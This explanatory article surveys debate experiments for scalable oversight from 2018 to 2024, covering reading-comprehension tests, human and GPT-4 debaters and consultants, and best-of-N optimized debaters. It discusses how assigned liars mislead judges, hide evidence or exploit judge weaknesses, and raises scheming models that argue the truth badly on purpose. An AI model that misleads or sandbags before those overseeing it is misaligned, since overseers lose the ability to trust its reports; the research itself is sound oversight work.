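# Debate experiments with optimized and dishonest AI debaters since 2023

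## How debate is meant to work, and the objection to the early experiments

Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debate researcher Julian Michael describes someone who asks an AI for a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, and then cannot give useful feedback on it because they don't understand the science. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI.

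Developers often train models by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, this training rewards whatever looks right. A second system could point out flaws in an answer, but the raters may not be able to tell whether those alleged flaws are real, so the criticism needs a critic too, and so on. Debate makes this series of criticisms into a game.

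For example, a question in one of the experiments described below is about the main concern of a machine-run alien ship that is carrying off a group of people in a science-fiction story. The correct answer is that it must deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it must deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge has not. One debater quotes the machine pleading with the passengers not to hurt themselves, because its masters would be displeased, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The other debater quotes the same lines and argues that bounty hunters would want their captives undamaged. The judge has to decide which answer the quotations support.

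Judge accuracy is the share of such questions that the judge answers correctly after the debate. The debaters' advantage in this example is an information asymmetry, meaning that they have seen evidence that the judge has not. A capability gap is a different kind of advantage, in which the debaters read more carefully, reason further or argue better than the judge. It would remain even if the judge could read the whole story.

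Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one debater argues for one answer without an opponent. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a consultant that wins points only if the judge picks its assigned answer. A consultant assigned the bounty-hunter answer is therefore as biased as a debater assigned the same answer. The judge can question the consultant, but no opponent points out that the story contains no bounty hunters. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, and the debaters are equally skilled in both, the improvement comes from having an opponent.

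### The 2018 proposal

In Irving and colleagues' game, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each debater maximizes its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The debaters would learn by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, as in the training of the Go program AlphaZero. After training, the developers can use the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

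Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. They also hoped that self-play would find something close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models would be about as strong as models trained without any safety measures, so that developers would give up little by using debate. They stated that the central claim is empirical and could hold in some settings and fail in others.

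The theoretical case for optimism is an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that answers a question q with yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater, Alice, supplies a supporting statement x, the answer is yes when there is some x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). This covers the larger class NP. If an opponent, Bob, then replies with y, the answer is yes when Alice has a statement that H accepts whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another quantifier. With a polynomial number of rounds, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,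 even if it needs exponentially long to do it. The paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

Counting primes shows why such a limited judge is enough. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and states the counts again, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number. The judge needs to do only some addition and one primality test to settle a question that nobody could have checked directly.

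But this works only if Bob can find the false half every time. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no errors, and Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only". Later work on obfuscated arguments challenges the assumption that Bob can always find the false half. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many steps that nobody can efficiently find the flawed one.

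In the proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. But in most of the experiments, the experimenters assign the sides, so one debater has to defend an answer they know to be wrong. Irving and colleagues did this too, reasoning that if the honest debater beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play optimally would become honest. With human debaters, there was another reason to assign sides, since people might otherwise tell the truth simply because they are inclined to.

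The other difference is why the judge is weaker than the debaters. Debate is meant for supervising systems that are more capable than people, but few such systems existed in 2018, so the experimenters gave the debaters information that the judge couldn't see. In the paper's words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". The reading experiments made the same substitution.

The paper's one machine experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, one claiming the true digit and one a false digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. Both chose their moves with a search program that tested 10,000 continuations per move against the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of the images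 correctly from six random pixels and 88.9% after a six-pixel debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, but the experimenters counted it as the winner if any of the nine possible lies succeeded, which is a fairly strict test. When the liar could instead adapt its lie during the debate, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

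This test was properly adversarial, though very far from language. Pixels can't be false, but a debater arguing about the alien ship can exaggerate, misdescribe a scene or play on what the judge already believes. Irving and colleagues worried about several such risks. Judges might side with whatever fits their prior opinions, a problem still under study in 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title states its main finding, covers five experiments with 507 people. Training might also go in circles. Both debaters could learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch, until one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues also conceded that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

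### Reading tests and human writers

Most of the language experiments have used one reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 texts. Three quarters of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the average length is about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). The question writers read each text in full. Other people then tried the questions with only 45 seconds to skim the text. On about half of the questions, most of these people chose a wrong answer, and Pang and colleagues labelled those questions "hard". With unlimited time, the majority vote of three readers was right on 93.5% of a sample of questions, against 55.4% for the best model in the 2021 paper.

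These properties suit debate because careful readers agree on the answer, so the experimenters know the truth, while someone who hasn't read the story can't work it out. For debates, researchers cut the four answer options down to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

The test has weaknesses too. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests that reuses 202 of the questions, reports that a few extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most questions in QuALITY, and that some questions contained annotation errors. Even for the hard questions, the people who validated QuALITY said in only 26.1% of their ratings that answering required a third of the text or more. A debater can therefore probably settle many questions with one well-chosen quotation. Bowman also pointed out that if the debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can read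 that and ignore the arguments.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the simplest version of debate, with one argument for each answer and no replies. People rather than language models wrote all the arguments. The team hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing platform Upwork and planned to use the results as training data for models later. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and included one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned ten cents each time a judge chose their argument for a correct answer and fifty cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

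The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story. They alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, and the story with the quotations and arguments. No judge saw the same question in more than one condition. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both skimmers and full readers. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The quotations seem to have helped, but the arguments added nothing.

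This result is narrower than the title suggests. Writers on opposing sides had picked the quotations, so the best-performing condition already contained part of a debate. Only the arguments written around the quotations failed to help. Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

Neither writer had answered the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They again hired freelancers as writers (ten according to the main text, twelve according to the appendix) and again paid them more for successfully defending a wrong answer. The alien ship example comes from this study. The writer rebutting the bounty-hunter argument said that the story mentions no bounty hunters and that the ship's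 masters want to study the passengers.

This time the team kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when judges also saw the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. When the team changed the payments to reward abstaining unless a judge was quite sure, the judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference. With only sixteen judges, the team could easily have missed an effect of a few points in either direction.

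In both studies the judge could look at the story, but only briefly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes this difference from its own design, which hides the story entirely. A judge who can search the text for a few minutes depends less on the debaters, so a debate can do less to help or mislead the judge.

### An assistant with no side to defend

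In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used no adversary and tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable AI assistant just by chatting with it. Their design, called sandwiching, uses tasks where the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, so that researchers can later judge the participants' answers against the experts'. This first trial used existing answer keys in place of experts.

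The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. On QuALITY with a five-minute limit, participants alone were right 48.6% of the time, the model reached 66.9% with the best prompting method, and participants using the model reached 76.8%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the figures were 57.2%, 65.6% and 75.4%. These figures come from four participants per task. The team excluded a fifth participant from each task because that person had beaten the model without help and so had nothing to gain from it.

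People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but they also became more confident, sometimes without good reason. Among the pooled answers given with the highest possible confidence, 12% were wrong on QuALITY and 19% on MMLU. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the assistant made them sound plausible. That assistant had no incentive to favor any answer, and a model rewarded for defending the wrong one would presumably have misled participants more. Bowman and colleagues did not think their results showed that this simple method would be good enough for more capable systems, and they called for trials of debate itself.

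### Five demands

The objection is that none of these experiments put a language model in the position that debate is designed for, where it gains by misleading a judge who can't easily catch it. Different people have raised different parts of this objection at different times. The division into five demands below is not any one author's, but it is useful because an experiment can meet one demand without meeting the others.

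1. The debaters must be optimized to win. Bowman and colleagues wrote that simple prompting can approximate debate, but that the full protocol requires a training objective with adversarial incentives for the two sides.
2. One debater must defend a falsehood as well as anyone could. This follows from the test that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which honesty has to beat any liar. Beating a half-hearted liar doesn't count for much.
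3. The debaters must be more capable than the judge. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), asked whether people could still judge accurately if the debaters were better than they are at persuasion and deception. Ansh Radhakrishnan, who led Anthropic's early debate experiments with language models, wrote in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* that a capability gap is probably closer to the situation people will eventually face than an information asymmetry is. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise asks for trials on tasks where AI systems could surpass people.
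4. The debaters must be free to discover deceptive strategies that nobody scripted. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes a research plan in which the debaters work out for themselves what convinces the judge, with no rules imposed from outside. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) asks for an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. Neither source makes this point against the experiments of 2022, but it applies to them. If a winning deception exists and training never came across it, a good score says nothing about what happens once a model finds it.
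5. Some of the debaters must have learned dishonesty, a disposition to mislead that they acquired in training and that no prompt asks for. Radhakrishnan proposed testing whether debate still works when the models are already scheming against their developers, and credited the idea to a post by the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt.

Assigning a debater to defend a wrong answer is a poor substitute for testing one that has learned to be dishonest. A model told to defend the bounty hunters is following instructions, and the experimenters know which side is false. A model with its own disposition to mislead might instead argue the true side badly on purpose. At his talk, Bowman was asked why debaters shouldn't simply argue for what they believe. He answered that nobody can assume that a model picks the side its evidence best supports, and he compared debate to a criminal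 trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

The early experiments were not equally far from meeting the demands.

| Experiment | Who argued | Pressure to win | Defended a falsehood? | Advantage over the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Irving and colleagues | Search program | 10,000 continuations per move, played against the judge | Yes | Saw the whole image |
| One turn, Parrish and colleagues | Human freelancers | Cash bonus | Yes, for five times the bonus | Had read the story |
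| Two turns, Parrish and colleagues | Human freelancers | Cash bonus | Yes, for a higher bonus | Had read the story |
| Assistant, Bowman and colleagues | Language model | None | No | Subject knowledge, or the full story |

Some early experiments had tried to make a falsehood win, using either a search program or freelancers with money at stake, who could argue however they liked within the length limit. None had used a capable language model to do the same, or tested learned dishonesty.

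A positive result without these conditions is weak evidence of safety. Let A(h, l) be the judge's accuracy when the honest debater uses strategy h and the liar uses strategy l. Anyone relying on debate needs to know the worst case, which is the lowest value of A(h, l) over all the strategies a liar might find. An experiment with one particular liar, l₀, measures only A(h, l₀), which is at least as high as the worst case and may be far higher. For example, if the debater with the bounty-hunter answer merely asserts it, nearly every judge will get the question right, but only because the liar made so little effort. Training against a judge makes the problem worse, because it rewards a model for finding strategies that lower the judge's accuracy when the model is defending the wrong answer.

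The same goes for the judge. A judge who is as clever as the debaters but hasn't read the story can still notice that "masters" doesn't imply "bounty hunters". Debate's success with such a judge is weak evidence that it would work with one who couldn't follow the inference even after reading the text.

Null results have the opposite problem. A weak honest debater makes debate look worse than it might be, since a better one could have raised the judge's accuracy against the same liar. In the one-turn study, the honest writers had 500 characters and no chance to reply, and their potential bonus was a fifth of their opponents'. Parrish and colleagues said that their study was not strong evidence against debate in general, and suggested that debate might need several turns to work.

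## Skilled human debaters defending wrong answers

The next reading experiment replaced the freelance writers with competitive debaters and let each debate run as long as the judge wanted. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University (NYU) to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. The others were six of the researchers and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The researchers wanted the strongest debaters they could get, as stand-ins for future AI systems.

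### A story the judge never sees

The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY. The team dropped any question that readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. The judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, whereas the judges in 2022 could skim the story themselves. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

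One debater was assigned the wrong answer. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. These quotations appeared in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word, but a debater could still lie about what they meant.

After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and could ask questions. The judge then either stopped or paid a small penalty for another round. The judge's score was

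S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Before the penalty, a judge who ends at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, so the liar had the same incentive to persuade as the honest debater. The judges' hourly pay didn't depend on their scores, and the team ranked everyone on leaderboards to motivate them.

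Consultants defended the wrong answer half of the time. They had twice as much space per turn as debaters, so the judge got the same amount of text per round as in a debate, and the judge could question them in the same way.

### What the judges got right

The team ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023, all with human judges. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the debater or consultant.

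| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | 0.17 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten points. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and given the sample sizes, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Michael and colleagues also didn't introduce consultancy until June, when the participants already had plenty of practice with debates. The result held when the team allowed for differences between individual judges (p = 0.049), but this adjustment doesn't correct for the judges having had less practice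 with consultancy.

Some of the questions were faulty or arguable. The team estimated from the debaters' own ratings of the answers that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

Michael and colleagues reported that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, measured in rounds. Debaters wrote more per round, however, and multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, which makes debates 89% as long. The difference in quotation was larger, with debaters revealing 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to back up everything with quotations because the judge has no reason to trust them, whereas a debater's claim becomes more believable if the opponent can't refute it.

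Judges were also better calibrated in debate, meaning their confidence was closer to how often they were right. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the two, so 0.11 is a gap of 11 percentage points. But in every setting, judges who were more than 90% sure were overconfident. Even in human debate, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

These confident mistakes lowered judges' scores considerably. The average score in human debate was −0.89, while a judge who reported 84% confidence every time would have averaged about −0.77, even after the penalty for length. In human consultancy the average was −1.24. Those judges picked the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and ending the session.

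### Why the result differs from 2022

Michael and colleagues point to three differences between their study and the earlier ones in which Parrish and colleagues found that arguments didn't help judges. Their debates had no fixed length, so a dishonest debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions but couldn't look at the story, whereas the earlier judges may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments.

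Hiding the story from judges probably matters most. People in the one-turn study were already right more than two thirds of the time with the story alone, so the arguments had less to add. The extra rounds are a weaker explanation, since debates averaged only 2.7 rounds and rebuttals had made no difference in 2022. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also found no benefit from rebuttals, although it tested language models on code, logic and math, with a critic free to agree. The judges' questions may have raised accuracy overall, but they can't explain the ten-point gap because consultancy judges could ask questions too.

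Another possible explanation, that the freelancers wrote badly in 2022, is not very convincing. Parrish and colleagues graded a sample of the freelancers' arguments and rebuttals against the best they could think of themselves, and the average scores were all above 7 out of 10.

The two groups also made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues' baseline already included quotations from both sides, whereas in consultancy one side chooses every quotation. The 2023 judges may have benefited mainly from seeing quotations that an opponent had picked. They might have done just as well without the accompanying arguments, but Michael and colleagues didn't test this.

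### How the judges went wrong

One debate shows how an opponent's reply can correct a misleading use of a quotation. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The liar quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favors "any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer. The honest debater replied that Pashkov betrays the Cubans after this conversation, and quoted a passage in which he leaves their invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended at 99% for the correct answer.

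In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same line about a disturbance. The judge was suspicious and asked for the best evidence for the other answer. The consultant quoted a sentence about the Cubans' arrest, but stopped two lines before the Cubans claim that a Russian has framed them. After eleven speeches, the judge wrote that the consultant might be hiding evidence, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. Michael and colleagues picked this example to show the contrast, so it may not be typical.

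They also reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong answer and tagged the causes, sometimes several per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the honest debater had no chance to answer whatever had persuaded the judge.

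"Honest" here only means defending the correct answer. In a debate about another story, the honest debater invented a second woman to explain away a killing and lost after the opponent exposed the lie.

Michael and colleagues argue that more skilled debaters should make fewer of the mistakes that make debates fail, whereas a more skilled consultant would hide evidence even better. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures imply only 24 failed debates and 25 failed consultancies. As they acknowledge, a better honest debater would presumably also face a better liar. Because they examined only sessions that ended in a wrong answer, they could find debates that a better honest debater would have won, but not debates that a better liar would have won. Bowman, a co-author, said in his talk that the study had taken many months of intensive work and that there might not be much easy improvement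 left on QuALITY.

### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

The GPT-4 sessions began in July 2023. The prompt explained the rules and included two example stories with transcripts of human sessions, but nobody trained the model to win. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, so there was no sign that an opponent helped. But the samples were just too small to rule out an advantage for debate as large as the one with human debaters.

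Michael and colleagues' main explanation is that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. On the Pashkov question, two copies of GPT-4 kept quoting the line about a disturbance to each other until the judge called the debate circular and voted for the correct answer with 65% confidence. Judges rated how well GPT-4 engaged with its opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

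GPT-4 was also less skilled than humans at defending wrong answers. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were even less accurate when GPT-4 defended the correct answer than when it defended the wrong one. Judges learned to ask it about the other answer or to request a summary of the whole story, and its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues suspected that this was partly because GPT-4 had been trained to be helpful and honest, and said that a better prompt might have made it more skilled.

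This is why people assigned to lie were a stronger test than a prompted model of that time. Consultancy looks safer than it is if the consultant lies badly. The next models had the same problem. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to have people who can't program judge debates about code. The researchers dropped it chiefly because they couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

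Better results on the reading task came within months. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael credits *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) with getting AI models to debate and persuade well, and says human judges then did better with debate than with consultancy.

Michael and colleagues also saw a trend in their four accuracy figures. When skilled people argue instead of GPT-4, accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If this trend continued, debate would become more useful as AI systems improved. But neither change is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides their skill at arguing.

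### Where the human test stops

The same people served as both debaters and judges, so the debaters were no more intelligent than the judges, and their only advantage was having read the story. The study therefore tests an information asymmetry. It provides little evidence about a capability gap and doesn't test learned dishonesty.

A few quotations were usually enough to settle a question. Michael and colleagues point out that this may not hold for some kinds of knowledge, such as intuition that an expert has built up from many cases and may not be able to put into words.

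The liars had little chance to find the best way of lying. The 19 participants held only 154 debates, while a model could play thousands of games against itself. Participants did learn the correct answer after each session, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Some of the liars also didn't try very hard. In one of the five randomly chosen human debates that Michael and colleagues printed, the liar gave up arguing and asked the judge for a vote because it would make them happy.

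The team acknowledged that its debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, in which case the 84% is partly due to the liars' mistakes. To find out, it wanted to optimize the debaters much harder, which it thought might be practical only with AI. It also warned against training only models that developers had already made helpful and honest, because such models might never find the most successful lies, and the honest side would then never learn to answer them. The team released its transcripts as training data, and NYU researchers later trained AI debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

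## Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Michael and colleagues wanted to see AI debaters under much stronger pressure to win. The easiest way to apply that pressure is to leave the model unchanged, have it write several arguments each turn, and use the one most likely to persuade the judge. Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength, mostly in this way, for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They measured whether judges became more or less accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

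The questions again came from the hard part of QuALITY, and the judge couldn't see the story. Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, each debater wrote up to 150 words at the same time as the other, while a consultant had 300 words, so judges read about the same amount of text either way. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The debaters were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2.1, all from 2023 or earlier.

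### Best of sixteen

Best-of-N means sampling N arguments and keeping the one that a scoring model rates most persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' version, the scoring model, which like the judge hasn't read the story, reads the debate so far with one of the debater's arguments added. Both debaters write at the same time, so a placeholder stands in for the opponent's next argument: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The scoring model then has to answer A or B, and the argument's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the debater's assigned answer. Only the argument with the highest score goes into the debate.

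For example, one question was about how a story's narrator regards a man named Gorb, who claims to come from another planet. Two candidate arguments quoted the story and concluded that the narrator dismisses him. One scored −0.00015 and the other −0.048, or probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. The first argument won, but the scoring model gave both high scores, presumably because the placeholder gave it nothing to weigh against them.

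In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was both the scoring model and the judge, so the researchers selected arguments using the same model that the debaters had to convince. They didn't tell the scoring model which answer was correct, and they gave debaters on both sides the same prompt. This matters because the method has to work on questions whose answers the developers don't know.

Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement, which worked less well. A critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of an argument, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the argument accordingly. GPT-4-Turbo with a choice of 16 criticisms won only 50.4% of its debates against unaided GPT-4-Turbo and lost 58.6% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-8.

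Best-of-N had a larger effect, particularly on the weakest model. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won 77% of its debates against the same model with a single argument. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains stopped at about 16 arguments, but the team also sampled with more randomness when generating 32, which may have made the arguments worse.

### A rating for each side

The 20 debaters were versions of the four models with different amounts of selection or refinement. They played a Swiss-style tournament, in which each debater meets opponents with similar results so far. Each debater faced four opponents, which made 40 matches. In each match, the two debaters debated 291 questions, then swapped sides and debated them again. Model judges often favor an answer because of its position on the page, so the judge read each debate twice, with the answers in opposite orders.

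An Elo rating is a skill score inferred from wins and losses, and it comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected share of debates that the first one wins is

W = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a predicted win rate of 50%. Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1 without selection to zero and chose the other ratings to best fit the observed win rates. Averaged over the judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 scored 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 scored −60.

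A single rating doesn't reveal whether debate favors the truth, since a persuasive debater may be persuasive on either side. So each debater also got one rating for defending correct answers, E_C, and one for defending wrong answers, E_I. When a model debates a copy of itself, the honest side wins exactly when the judge picks the correct answer. The formula therefore predicts judge accuracy:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

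Suppose a model's rating is 200 points higher when it argues the correct side. The exponent is then −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316. Since 1/(1 + 0.316) is about 0.76, the judge should be right in about 76% of the debates.

Only the gap between the two ratings matters here. The following debaters are invented to illustrate this.

| Hypothetical debater | Rating on the correct side | Rating on the wrong side | Predicted judge accuracy |
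|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 100 | 0 | 64% |
| Improves equally on both sides | 300 | 200 | 64% |
| Improves more on the correct side | 300 | 100 | 76% |
| Improves more on the wrong side | 200 | 200 | 50% |

All three improved debaters would win more debates, but they would affect the judge very differently. Whether optimization helps therefore depends on which side gains more from it.

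In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, though with the same judge. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating, as expected from the tournament results.

### Accuracy with model and human judges

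For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 supplied all the arguments.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

With the full story, the model judge reached 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. These percentages come from only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy with every model judge on a larger set of 400. The 60% accuracy of people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so comparisons with it are rougher.

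The human judges were fluent English speakers from an annotation company and earned $35 an hour. The team started with 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their choices. It didn't select them by accuracy, because in a real application nobody would know the correct answers. The judges made 953 judgments in the final test.

In half the conditions, judges read a finished transcript, and in the others they could question the debaters or the consultant after each round. Debate beat consultancy in both versions (p = 0.001 for transcripts and p = 0.048 with questions). The judges' questions did not affect their accuracy in debate.

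A difference in the prompts complicates the comparison. Khan and colleagues told consultants that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". They gave debaters this advice only in the version with questions, so the debaters in the finished transcripts may have lied more timidly than the consultants. Debate also beat consultancy when both had the advice, but that result has weaker statistical support.

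Judges in debates tended to be slightly underconfident, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges had been overconfident when they felt most sure. Judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. Combining up to six people's judgments of the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%.

The team read every case in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose its quotations badly. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the debater overlooked it or repeated an earlier quotation instead. In 26%, the honest debater didn't respond properly to its opponent, and in 25% the judge misread something or missed key evidence. One failure could have several causes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the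 key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters were limiting accuracy, so stronger models should raise it further. As in Michael and colleagues' study, a list of failures isn't enough to establish this, because the dishonest debaters would improve too. The tournament is better evidence because it measured both sides, and the honest side gained more.

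### Why better consultants made judges worse

By contrast, the judge became less accurate as best-of-N made consultants more persuasive, because consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to give answers people approve of already argue well for the truth and badly for falsehoods, so selection has more room to improve their false arguments.

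This explanation would apply to debaters too, but in debate the honest side gained more, so the difference must come from having an opponent. As in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge may benefit mainly from seeing quotations from both sides, rather than from the opponent's replies. Neither debater has seen the other's argument in the first round, and the model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Extra rounds made the weaker judges worse.

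Part of the downward trend is also arithmetic, because half of the consultants defend wrong answers. If the judge believes 90 consultants out of 100, at least 40 of those are wrong, so the judge can be right at most 60 times. A judge who believed all 100 would be right 50 times. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael objected that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which makes the 54% in the table look more like a weakness of the judge than of consultancy. Human judges were harder to fool, and their 78% accuracy is a fairer baseline.

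### Other judges

Selecting arguments for how well they persuade one judge could favor arguments that exploit that judge's weaknesses. To check for this, Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not been used in the selection. These judges were also more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, though GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge throughout.

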